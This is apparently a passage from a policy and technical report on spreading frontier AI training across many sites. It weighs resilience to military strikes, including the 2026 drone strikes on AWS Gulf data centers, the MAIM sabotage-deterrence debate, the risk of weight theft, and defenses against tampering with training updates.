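For a project with only one site, f is 1 and no training continues in the meantime, so the delay is T, even if the developer has a backup of the weights. The table assumes that replacement takes 180 days.

| Sites destroyed at day 50 of 100 | Capacity left | Delay without replacement | Delay with replacement after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 90% | 5.6 days | 5.6 days |
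| 3 of 10 | 70% | 21 days | 21 days |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 50 days | 50 days |
| 9 of 10 | 10% | 450 days | 162 days |
| The only site | None | The run never finishes | 180 days |

The timing of an attack matters much more for a dispersed run. Losing one of ten sites delays the run by ten days if it happens on day 10, but by only about one day if it happens on day 90. A single-site run is delayed by 180 days in both cases, although a model that is 90 percent trained may already be good enough to use.

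The delay from losing a site also depends on how many sites share the work. If a developer split a run equally between two campuses, losing one would double the remaining time. In Epoch AI's 23-site design, the largest site does about 8 percent of the work, so losing it with 50 days left would add about four days.

The single-site figure is a worst case because large developers have other chips. They could finish the run on chips diverted from serving customers or running experiments. But if the run needs one tightly linked cluster, this works only if enough of those chips are in one place. A developer that has already built the links and software for multi-site training could combine smaller groups of chips, so preparing for dispersal also makes it easier to recover from a strike.

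### Continuing without the missing site

These delays hold only if the surviving sites resume work almost immediately. In a synchronous run, the surviving sites stop at the end of the current step because the missing site's gradients never arrive. The software then has to detect the loss, remove the site from the exchange and divide its share of the batch among the others. If the total batch stays the same, each step takes longer but produces the same update as it would with all the sites running.

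A single pause of this kind adds little to the delay. Even if engineers needed a full day to restart the run, losing one of ten sites would delay it by 6.6 days instead of 5.6. Google's system for Gemini 2.5 recovered from much smaller losses within tens of seconds.

Repeated disruption is a bigger problem. If a synchronous run needs an hour to recover whenever a site or cable fails, it would lose about 4 percent of its time with one failure a day, and half its time with one every two hours. An attacker might cause these failures by repeatedly cutting power or network links, without destroying any chips.

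Decoupled DiLoCo avoids most of this loss because its learners don't wait for one another. If one of eight learners goes offline for an hour, the project loses an eighth of that hour's work.

Runs that split the model's layers between sites, called pipeline parallelism, are more fragile because losing a site removes some of the layers. The developer would have to load the missing layers from a saved copy onto machines at the remaining sites, which would need enough spare memory to hold them.

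### Google's failure simulations

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google researchers tested how well Decoupled DiLoCo copes with constant hardware failures. They simulated machines with up to 2.4 million chips and assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, which they call an aggressive rate. With 1.2 million chips, that means a failure every 26 seconds. Each failure removes a whole group of linked chips, which returns after a random delay.

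The table compares three arrangements by goodput, the share of time spent on useful training. In ordinary data-parallel training, any failure stops the whole run. Elastic data-parallel training drops the affected group and continues with the rest, but everything pauses for tens of seconds while the system reconfigures. In Decoupled DiLoCo, only the affected learner pauses.

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
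|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data-parallel | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

On 1.2 million chips, 100 days of work would take about 114 days with eight learners, 172 days with elastic training and 370 days without elasticity. With eight learners, at least one was training at practically every moment. The researchers' rule of thumb is that M learners have the same goodput as a single-learner system with 1/M as many chips. This matches the table, where eight learners on 1.2 million chips and elastic training on 150,000 both reach 88 percent.

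Frequent failures did not noticeably harm the model. A model with five billion weights, trained with eight learners, had an average text score of 69.8 both without failures and with failures as frequent as those of a 1.2-million-chip machine. In these runs, the researchers simulated the loss of chips by shrinking the batch.

The simulations model random chip failures, not a planned attack on several sites. Random failures are spread across all the learners, and the affected chips soon come back. But a strike could remove a whole learner for the rest of the run, and a coordinated attack could remove several at once. If four of eight equal learners were permanently lost, goodput could not exceed 50 percent of the original capacity.

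Another of Google's experiments comes closer to the loss of whole sites. Google trained a model with two billion weights on four permanent learners and let up to 12 more join for part of the time, as if spare chips became available at night. The run lost three-quarters of its learners when all 12 left, but its average text score was 60.7, compared with 60.6 for a run that kept four learners throughout. However, these departures were planned, and the permanent learners were never at risk. INTELLECT-1 became unstable when it unexpectedly lost a third of its nodes.

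### What the sites still share

Spreading the chips across many sites protects the project less if all the sites depend on the same cable, grid or program. An attacker could then stop all or much of the project without hitting most of the sites.

A ring of fiber, as in Epoch AI's design, still connects every site after one cut, because data can travel around the ring in the other direction. Two cuts split the sites into two groups that can't exchange gradients. Destroying two sites that aren't neighbors also splits the ring if the cables end inside the buildings. With 23 equal sites, the 21 survivors could end up in groups of 10 and 11. If only the larger group continued, the project would lose over half its capacity, and a run with 50 days left would finish about 55 days late. If a cable also ran around each building, all 21 survivors would stay connected and the delay would be about five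 days.

Cross-links between distant parts of the ring would also help, even with about a ten-thousandth of the ring's bandwidth. If an attack on the cables split the ring, each half could train synchronously as one DiLoCo replica and exchange compressed changes with the other over a cross-link. A developer could therefore train synchronously by default and switch to DiLoCo only after such an attack. Nobody has tested this switch at frontier scale.

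Power is a second dependency the sites share. The gas plants in Epoch AI's design are all in the eastern United States, most of which is on one synchronized grid. A large enough blackout could affect many sites at once, and several plants may depend on the same gas pipeline. Spreading sites across separate grids reduces this risk but makes the links between them longer.

Decoupled DiLoCo also depends on its syncer to merge the learners' changes. A developer could keep spare copies of the syncer in several places at little cost, because it needs no AI chips. Google's researchers describe the syncer as having few ways to fail, but they are discussing hardware faults rather than attacks. If an attacker disabled every copy, the learners could keep training for a while, but their weights would drift apart.

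Control software may be the most serious weakness, because the same program usually starts, stops and updates the work at every site. Someone who gained control of it could halt all the sites as easily as one. The sites also share the engineers who know how to repair a failing run, and those engineers may all work in the same city.

The supply of chips affects how long the damage lasts. Blocking deliveries would increase T, the time needed to replace destroyed chips, though it would not stop a run whose chips are already installed. Dispersal would not prevent this delay, since all the sites buy from the same few manufacturers.

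### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report that this was the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data center. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and gave Amazon's support for the US military as the reason.

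Amazon had designed its services to survive the loss of a data center. It divides each region into at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers. The zones of a region are all within 100 kilometers of one another (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The sites had guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these offer no protection against missiles.

According to an AWS incident log (2026), objects struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates on March 1 and started a fire. The fire department then cut off the power supply and the backup generators, which took down the zone. Amazon's main storage service, S3, kept working normally, as did customers' applications that were spread over several zones. But some network functions failed across the region, and customers moving to the other two zones had to wait longer for machines.

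About 17 hours later, a second Emirati zone lost power. Many requests to S3, which Amazon had built to withstand the loss of one zone, began to fail. Customers could no longer start new machines anywhere in the region, and the web console and command-line tools for managing their systems stopped working properly. Existing machines in the third zone were still running. The log's first reports of trouble in the second Emirati zone and in a zone in Bahrain are three minutes apart. A drone had come down near a data center in Bahrain and damaged it.

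The Bahrain region at first kept running on its remaining zones. Amazon urged customers to leave, and most did before damage to a second zone in April made the whole region unavailable, according to AWS updates reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*. For those who stayed, losing control of their systems was as serious as losing machines. According to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the database company's customers could not change, move, back up or restore their systems in Bahrain.

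In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in the first Emirati zone. It said the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its multi-zone services were designed to withstand, as InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they had copied in time. Amazon was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

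Redundancy within a region therefore protected customers against only the first strike, while copies in other regions protected them against both. This is a reason not to rely on several buildings in one region for AI training, since they can all lie in the same war zone. A training run would also need control software that keeps working if any one region is lost.

The case is less reassuring for a frontier developer for two reasons. Amazon's customers had time to react, 17 hours in the Emirates and several weeks in Bahrain, but a rival trying to stop a training run would presumably strike all its targets at once. Each customer also needed only a small part of Amazon's capacity elsewhere, whereas a frontier run needs hundreds of megawatts. The head of an AWS partner company told Haranas that computing capacity is already scarce.

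More than six months after the first strike, Amazon had not restored either region, which also suggests that 180 days is not a pessimistic estimate of how long replacement would take. However, Amazon was working in a conflict zone and had less reason to hurry than a company whose frontier training run had stalled.

An attacker already at war may be willing to hit many sites. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that on March 11 a news outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards listed 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, including facilities of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. But reaching four nearby countries with drones is far easier than striking sites spread across the United States or China.

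### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want AI projects to remain vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

The argument concerns superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of it might be able to dominate all the others, and losing control of it would endanger every state. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage a project to build it before the project succeeds. If every state expects sabotage, none should attempt a sudden bid for dominance.

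MAIM depends on sabotage being feasible. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy, with options ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers, and say that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that states announce how they would escalate, make their data centers more transparent and build them far from cities. The argument for missile strikes rests on an unstated assumption that a project has few enough vital sites for an attacker to disable it without starting a much larger war.

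Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney dispute that in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They argue that a country can rebuild its data centers, move training elsewhere, decentralize it or put it underground. Unlike a nuclear strike, which is almost certain to cause terrible damage, an attack on an AI project might achieve little. It could also provoke severe retaliation. They point out that a 2018 US policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A potential attacker may not take that risk for an uncertain delay, and its rival may not believe the threat.

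Wildeford and Delaney also suggest that distributed computing could hide a project, but this is less convincing for frontier training. Dispersal makes a frontier project harder to destroy but may not hide it, because sites of several hundred megawatts are still easy to spot.

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, similarly argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably delay a project, not prevent it from succeeding. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved copy if someone interferes. Destroying the hardware is difficult when it is spread out, of different types and run by different organizations, because operators can switch off the remaining machines before an attack reaches them. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges,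 probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Bombs and missiles would also have trouble reaching all the hardware.

If a company trains at ten sites, a missile strike has to reach each one separately, as MIRI says. But the sites may use the same chips and software and have the same operator, so a cyberattack that works at one could work at all ten. Dispersal therefore weakens the claim that sabotage is easy, though mainly for physical attacks. To gain similar protection against hackers, a developer would have to use different software, credentials and staff at different sites, which would complicate its operations.

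In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that most AI companies have lax security. They add that states could block the fragile supply chains for advanced chips for months or years. In their view, protecting a project against all these threats would take so much time and effort that the project would fall behind its competitors.

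Hendrycks and Khoja's point about underground sites applies to gigawatt campuses but is weaker for small ones. After the Gulf strikes, the Emirates began considering underground data centers, according to the headline of the Tom's Hardware article *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Dispersal also looks cheaper than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, at least by Epoch AI's calculation. Their argument about chip supply is stronger, because dispersal doesn't make replacing chips any faster.

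Even so, sabotage can be worthwhile without stopping a project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage forces a rival to spend money on protection, slows it down and discourages the riskiest methods. They are most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They say that in most projections this would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. MIRI objects that it might happen too fast for rivals to respond.

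### How many sites a long delay would require

A delay of one to five years would be long enough to matter in such a rivalry, and the arithmetic above helps to judge whether strikes could cause one. If a run had 50 days of work left, an attacker could delay it by a year only by destroying at least 88 percent of its capacity. With ten equal sites, the attacker would have to destroy nine, and the developer would have to take more than 400 days to replace them. To delay the run by five years, the attacker would have to destroy all ten and keep the developer from replacing them for the whole time.

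An attacker could set back a longer program with fewer strikes. If a project had at least a year of work left and needed two years to replace lost chips, destroying half its capacity would delay it by a year. Strikes are therefore much more threatening when followed by a blockade of chip supplies. Destroying only one of ten sites would gain the attacker little with or without a blockade, since the delay could not exceed 73 days even if replacing the chips took two years.

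### Whether harder targets steady a rivalry

Under nuclear deterrence, protecting a country's weapons can make both sides safer, because neither can win by striking first. By the same reasoning, dispersing AI projects should discourage a limited strike, because a government is unlikely to attack another great power to gain six days.

MAIM's stability depends on each side being able to disable the other's project. If dispersal removes that ability, a state that fears a rival's superintelligence has to accept the danger, negotiate or plan a larger attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They expect rivals to treat heavy protection, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as a sign of hostile intentions. They also warn that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war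 if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

A larger attack could do much more harm to civilians. An attacker that can't stop a project by hitting one remote campus may turn to power grids, chip factories or the people who run the project. If the sites are next to power plants that also supply towns, as in Epoch AI's design, even strikes on the data centers could cut power to households. MIRI sees a similar danger in MAIM generally. Because sabotage can't guarantee that a project fails, the deterring state may have to threaten punishment instead, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

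Dispersal also gives an attacker a reason to act early. The same strike causes a longer delay when more work remains, and it destroys more if the developer hasn't finished spreading out. A state might therefore attack while its rival is still building new sites, when it has less evidence of what the project is for.

The Gulf strikes don't show whether dispersal would restrain a great power or provoke it, because Iran was already at war and its targets were in smaller countries. CSIS proposes that the United States treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country itself. Such a policy would reinforce the effect of dispersal, since an attacker would need many strikes instead of one, and each would risk war. But it would not reassure a government that believes it is about to lose its independence.

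MIRI would prefer to set limits much earlier, on the production of advanced chips or on their concentration in data centers, where other states can check compliance more easily. Dispersal complicates the second limit, because inspectors would have to add up the capacity of many sites and determine which of them work together. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states might agree to keep their computing centralized so that each remains vulnerable to the others. Developers would then have to give up the protection of dispersal, which costs them little, and find enough electricity for each run in one place.

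## Do more sites make theft and tampering easier?

More sites usually make theft easier, because each site that trains a full replica is another place to steal the whole model. The effect on tampering depends on how the developer merges the sites' work. One corrupted site can damage the whole model, but uncorrupted sites can help expose the corruption.

### Copies of the weights

With data parallelism or DiLoCo, a developer with ten training sites has at least ten full copies of the model, and a thief can pick the site with the weakest security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model from its developer. One is to find an extra copy that the developer protects less carefully, so RAND recommends keeping weights in a few centrally managed places.

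Reinforcement learning and serving users both spread the weights further. In reinforcement learning, every site that generates rollouts needs the whole model. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that companies run finished models on rented chips, in shared data centers and at distant sites. If a developer trains a model at ten sites and later serves it from the same ten, training there adds no new places to steal the weights from, but it exposes them earlier.

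If sites split the model's layers between them in a pipeline, each site holds only part of the model, which limits what a thief can take from any one of them. This protection disappears if the developer also keeps a full backup at each site to recover from a strike. RAND warns that even a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might give a thief dangerous capabilities, but that warning is about stealing some of the experts. A block of layers would probably be less useful on its own.

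### The chance of at least one breach

Suppose an attacker has a probability p of breaching any one site, and the sites' defenses hold or fail independently. With n sites,

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each site independently has a 2 percent chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 6 percent with three sites and 18 percent with ten. However, having more sites reduces the damage from a strike on one of them. Losing one of three equal sites halfway through a 100-day run would delay it by 25 days, compared with 5.6 days for losing one of ten.

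To bring the total risk for ten sites back to 2 percent, the developer would have to reduce the risk at each site to 0.2 percent. One neglected site can offset much of that reduction. If nine sites have a risk of 2 percent and the tenth has 10 percent, the total is 25 percent.

Using more sites makes theft less likely if the model is split between them. If ten sites form five pairs, with one site in each pair holding half the layers and the other holding the rest, a thief must steal from one site of each kind. The chance of getting both halves is about 0.9 percent, less than half the risk at a single campus.

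Real sites wouldn't be independent. RAND notes that states invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used software and then exploit them in many operations. Ten sites with the same software share its flaws, and a stolen administrator's password may open all of them. If s is the chance of a breach that opens every site at once, and q is the chance of a purely local breach at each site, then

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − s) × (1 − q)ⁿ

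The table keeps the risk for a single site at about 2 percent.

| Sites | All risk local | Three-quarters of the risk shared | All risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 6% | 2% |
| 23 | 37% | 12% | 2% |

The simple formula therefore overstates how much extra sites help a thief. Using different software at each site would make it harder to sabotage them all at once, but it would also give a thief more separate flaws to look for.

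The 2 percent figure is only an illustration, and the risk from a capable state could be much higher. RAND defines five security levels, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, estimates that most frontier developers are between SL2 and SL3, the level that stops criminal groups and insiders. If a state had a 50 percent chance of breaching any one site, a single campus would offer poor protection, and the state would almost certainly breach at least one of ten independent sites.

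### Long links and limits on outgoing data

A dispersed run sends its gradients over long cables that someone could tap. An eavesdropper who knew the weights at one point in the run and recorded every later update could in principle reconstruct the finished model.

Encryption is the usual defense, and RAND expects it from SL2 upward. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a nonprofit task force, calls for two encryption devices in a row on each link, made by different suppliers so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. The draft leaves open whether even this would keep out the most capable states.

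Limiting the data that leaves a site is harder to combine with multi-site training. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes early limits of this kind, among more than 100 controls aimed mainly at attackers other than states. For SL4, RAND suggests hardware that caps a site's total output at, for example, 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights can be compressed at least 16-fold with little loss of quality, so a safe cap has to be tighter than their uncompressed size suggests.

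For a model with one trillion weights at 16 bits, a yearly limit of 5 percent of the model's size is 100 gigabytes. A single DiLoCo exchange at four bits per weight sends 500 gigabytes, five times that limit. SparseLoCo's messages were about 1.7 percent of the model's size in the tests by Sarfi and colleagues, so three exchanges would use up the year's limit.

A developer could treat all its sites and the encrypted links between them as one protected area and apply the cap only at the outer edge. The security of the whole area would then depend on those links. Thiergart and colleagues instead confine each group of machines that can read the weights to one facility. Any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted storage devices. They say this may make multi-site training infeasible. They offer one speculative alternative, in which sites train by reinforcement learning and exchange gradients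 once a day by courier.

Daily exchanges would be far less frequent than any that researchers have tested. In pretraining with five-second steps, a replica would take 17,280 steps between exchanges, while Douillard and colleagues tried at most 2,000. In reinforcement learning with 1,500-second updates, each trainer would make about 58 updates on its own, compared with eight in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments.

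Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought output limits were extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

### Staff, governments and standards

More sites also need more technicians, guards and contractors. Each site needs two vetted people on duty at all times so that nobody handles the machines alone. That takes at least nine people working 40 hours a week, or 90 for ten sites. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have authorized access to the weights, so the sites would have to prevent most of these workers from reading them.

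Confidential computing is meant to make that possible. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area and runs only approved code, so someone who controls the surrounding computer can't read them. NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, calls it a critical advance for companies that run sensitive work in the cloud. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it in 2024, although it wasn't yet ready for production use.

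Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on the server's ordinary processor, and vendors don't claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks, which a dishonest technician at a remote site could attempt. New security features take years to build into chips, so developers have to request them long before building the sites.

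Sites in several countries expose the weights to more governments. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that local law, even in an allied country, may let a government compel a company to disclose data or change its operations. The host government could also use its control over the site as leverage in a dispute. Brookings proposes deciding which work can go to which country. But pretraining, generating rollouts and serving users all require the weights, so a cautious developer would keep all three at home and give up the land and electricity available abroad.

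Since a thief can choose the weakest site, every site needs to meet the same standard. AI data centers don't yet have a finished one. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026) includes an SL3 standard from RAND, the SL5 draft and a government framework. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published a draft study of the security gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, the same month. Existing standards may not transfer easily. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data center security standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods from ordinary corporate networks may be infeasible at the data rates of AI systems.

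### How one replica can corrupt the rest

An intruder may want to alter the model instead of stealing it. Suppose eight replicas each send a change to one weight. Seven send 0.07, and the eighth, which an attacker controls, sends 10. The average is 1.31, almost 19 times what the other seven sent, and every site applies it. The median, or middle value, would still be 0.07.

Robust merging methods use the same idea. Krum picks the contribution closest to its neighbors. Bulyan makes several such selections and then averages the values nearest the middle. Both methods rely on most replicas being honest.

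Real contributions differ much more than those in the example, even among DiLoCo replicas that no one has tampered with, so a small, steady distortion may be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Discarding unusual contributions can also remove what a replica learned from unusual text.

Robust merging can make a dispersed project harder to tamper with than a single campus. An attacker who controls one of ten sites supplies only a tenth of the contributions, and the other nine can outweigh them. At a single campus, the same attacker might control every replica.

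### Checking the work of untrusted machines

Krum and Bulyan compare updates from different replicas, so they can't check the results that machines in a pipeline pass from one group of layers to the next. Doing every calculation twice would expose false results but take up half the computing power. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that uses less computing power, in which trusted machines between the groups keep a running average of the results passing through. The trusted machines measure in four ways how far each worker's results depart from that average, and ban a worker after five suspicious results or one extreme one.

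In the tests below, at least a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious, though sometimes only some of them attacked at once. Lower loss is better.

| Model and attack | Loss without attack | With checks | Without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, workers send only zeros | 3.82 | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| 0.6 billion, attackers imitate the running average | 3.82 | 3.84 | 7.78 |
| 0.6 billion, mixed attacks by 37.5% of workers | 3.82 | 3.83 | Not reported |
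| 4 billion, mixed attacks, 176 workers | 3.67 | 3.71 | Not reported |
| 0.6 billion, workers reverse the sign of 1% of gradient values | 3.82 | 3.99 | 3.98 |

The checks stopped the most destructive attacks, usually within a few steps. They were less accurate against mixed attacks. In the smaller model's test, about one in six workers they flagged was honest, and in the larger model's test, they missed almost a third of the attackers.

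They completely missed the attack in the last row, which raised the loss by more than 4 percent. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too weak to detect do limited harm, but if the conversion from Charles and colleagues' experiments applied here, making up for the higher loss would take more than twice the computation.

The method also needs an honest majority of workers at every stage, trusted machines for the first and last layers, and a starting period without attackers. Assigning workers to stages at random helps secure the majority, but only in large networks. Under Dolatabadi and colleagues' formula, a network of 16 stages with 100 workers each can tolerate about a third of them being malicious, with 95 percent confidence, but the formula gives no guarantee when each stage has only eight workers.

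Adding Krum or Bulyan had no significant effect on the loss, so the two kinds of defense can work together. But the attackers in these experiments were trying to ruin the training run, and the results don't show that the checks would catch an attacker who plants a hidden behavior while leaving the loss almost unchanged.

Open networks need such checks because they accept strangers. In INTELLECT-2, too, other machines checked the rollouts. Theft is less of a concern for open networks. Every participant in Covenant-72B held a full copy of the weights, so they were never secret. A company with ten guarded sites should have few machines run by dishonest people, but its weights are secret and its attackers may be much more skilled.

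Such a company can also repeat a random sample of training steps at another site. If an attacker tampers with 300 steps and the company repeats 1 percent of all steps, it has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one altered step. It would probably miss an attack that altered only one. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject sampling because some attacks ruin a run within a few steps, but a company would notice that damage and could return to a saved copy of the model. Sampling works only if the second site can reproduce the results exactly and the attacker doesn't control both sites.

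### Insiders and suppliers at a single campus

At a single campus, one dishonest administrator may be able to reach everything, and one compromised shipment of equipment may affect every machine. These risks aren't a good argument for dispersal as a protection against theft. If ten sites each hold a full copy of the model, insiders at any of them might reach all of it, and a compromised part from a shared supplier could end up at all ten.

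The argument that more sites can improve security is stronger for tampering than for theft. If each site has its own administrators, and no one person can change the software at every site, a single insider can corrupt only one site. A developer gets this benefit only if it deliberately divides control.

Some leaks have little to do with the number of sites. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers can protect the techniques behind their models. The experts consulted for it thought that attackers at every level could readily exploit careless or disloyal staff and weak procedures. The main defense it describes is compartmentalization, which limits how much information any one person or system has. Technicians at a new site don't need to know the training methods, and researchers who do know them can leak them wherever the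 chips are.

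## Does a dispersed project keep the advantage of scale?

A project has an advantage of scale if it can put more computation into one coordinated effort than any rival can. Dispersal wastes some of that computation, but the developer can still be ahead because several sites together can draw far more power than one campus. Dispersal does not add chips, so it helps rivals catch up only if they already own or can rent enough of them.

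### The break-even campus

Suppose a developer powers ten gigawatts of computing, divided equally among ten sites. If dispersal multiplies the time or computation that a model needs by a factor k, a single campus would do equally well with

break-even campus = total power ÷ k

The table applies this to the penalties found in calculations and experiments so far.

| Way of training across the sites | k | Break-even campus |
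|---|---|---|
| Synchronous over dedicated fiber, 5% time loss | 1.05 | 9.5 GW |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas, as measured by Charles and colleagues at 2.4 billion weights | 1.25 | 8.0 GW |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas, by Epoch AI's estimate | 1.5 | 6.7 GW |
| The same estimate plus 5% idle time | 1.58 | 6.3 GW |
| 10,000 separate replicas, by Epoch AI's extrapolation | 6 | 1.7 GW |

These figures assume that the campus and the sites use the same chips and open on the same date, and that all their power goes into one training run. With a penalty of 1.5, a dispersed project has the advantage if the largest available campus has less than two-thirds of the project's capacity. With a 5 percent time loss, that threshold rises to 95 percent.

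No campus under construction comes close to either limit. The largest that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts of IT power by the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design has about 7.4 gigawatts of IT power, and at that ratio Fairwater's total power would be 3.1 gigawatts. A dispersed ten-gigawatt project ready at the same time could do the work of 3.1 Fairwaters with synchronous training, or 2.2 with a penalty of 1.5.

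Ten gigawatts by 2028 is a generous assumption, though. The five largest planned campuses total 9.1 gigawatts of IT power, but each serves a different developer. Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, is a more realistic case. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projects that it will have more than nine gigawatts by 2029, from Abilene and six other US sites. If that figure includes cooling and other overhead, roughly 6.4 gigawatts would reach the computing hardware. That is 3.7 times the planned capacity of Stargate's New Mexico campus, or 2.4 times after a penalty of 1.5.

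A penalty of this size is also small compared with the annual growth in computation used for frontier training. In *Scaling Intelligence*, Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expect that computation to keep growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a 1.5-fold penalty sets a developer back three to three and a half months.

A single campus would eventually catch up with the dispersed project. To match 7.4 gigawatts of IT power spread over ten sites, it would need 4.9 gigawatts if dispersal carries the larger penalty, or 7.0 if it carries the smaller one. The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a campus would reach 4.9 gigawatts 11 months after Fairwater opens and 7.0 after 16 months. But the record will take about 18 months to rise from Colossus 2's present 1.246 gigawatts to Fairwater's 2.263,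 a doubling every 21 months. At that pace, the dispersed project would stay ahead for two to three years.

### When one campus is enough

The comparison overstates the case for dispersal because it assumes that all ten gigawatts go into one run. Epoch AI and EPRI estimate that training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of AI power. Much of this work can be spread across separate sites. In the three hypothetical projects considered earlier, only 23 to 55 percent of the computing needed either one tightly linked site or multi-site training.

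A developer with ten gigawatts could therefore put 2.3 to 5.5 gigawatts at one campus and spread the rest across other sites without any penalty. Fairwater, at the equivalent of 3.1 gigawatts, falls within this range. The developer would have to run the different kinds of work at the same time, for example by pretraining the next model at the campus while the other sites generate rollouts for the current one.

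If the developer had no such campus, only the part that needs tight links would incur the penalty:

k = 1 + 0.5 × share of computing that needs tight links

For shares of 23 to 55 percent, k is between 1.12 and 1.28, and the break-even campus is between 7.8 and 9.0 gigawatts. Training must be split across sites once this tightly linked part is too large for the largest campus. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. One very large campus might supply 4 gigawatts, but 16 gigawatts is several times the capacity of any site now under construction.

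### Finding the power

The main reason to spread out is that electricity is easier to find in smaller amounts. Rock Springs in Maryland, the plant with the most spare capacity in Epoch AI's design, runs only at times of peak demand, so it generates only 2 percent of what it could in a year. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if they cut their consumption for 22 hours a year.

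Such cuts would slow a dispersed run only slightly. At 22 hours a year, each site would face about six hours of cuts over 100 days. Even if all ten sites shut down completely at different times and a synchronous run stopped for each of them, it would lose 60 hours, or 2.5 percent of its time. Decoupled DiLoCo would lose about a tenth of that.

Connecting to the grid takes longer for large sites. Utilities need more than 55 months to process requests for 200 megawatts or more. Splitting a project into ten one-gigawatt sites doesn't avoid this delay, because each site is still well above 200 megawatts, as is every site in Epoch AI's design. But splitting does let a developer apply in several regions at once and start with whichever site gets power first.

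Utilities also worry about paying for lines and power plants that a single customer might abandon. Epoch AI expects them to prefer several smaller contracts, because they could more easily find new customers for a few hundred megawatts than for ten gigawatts. The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry six to seven gigawatts over long distances, so a ten-gigawatt campus on the grid would need more than one. China, India and the European Union have some lines that carry over ten gigawatts.

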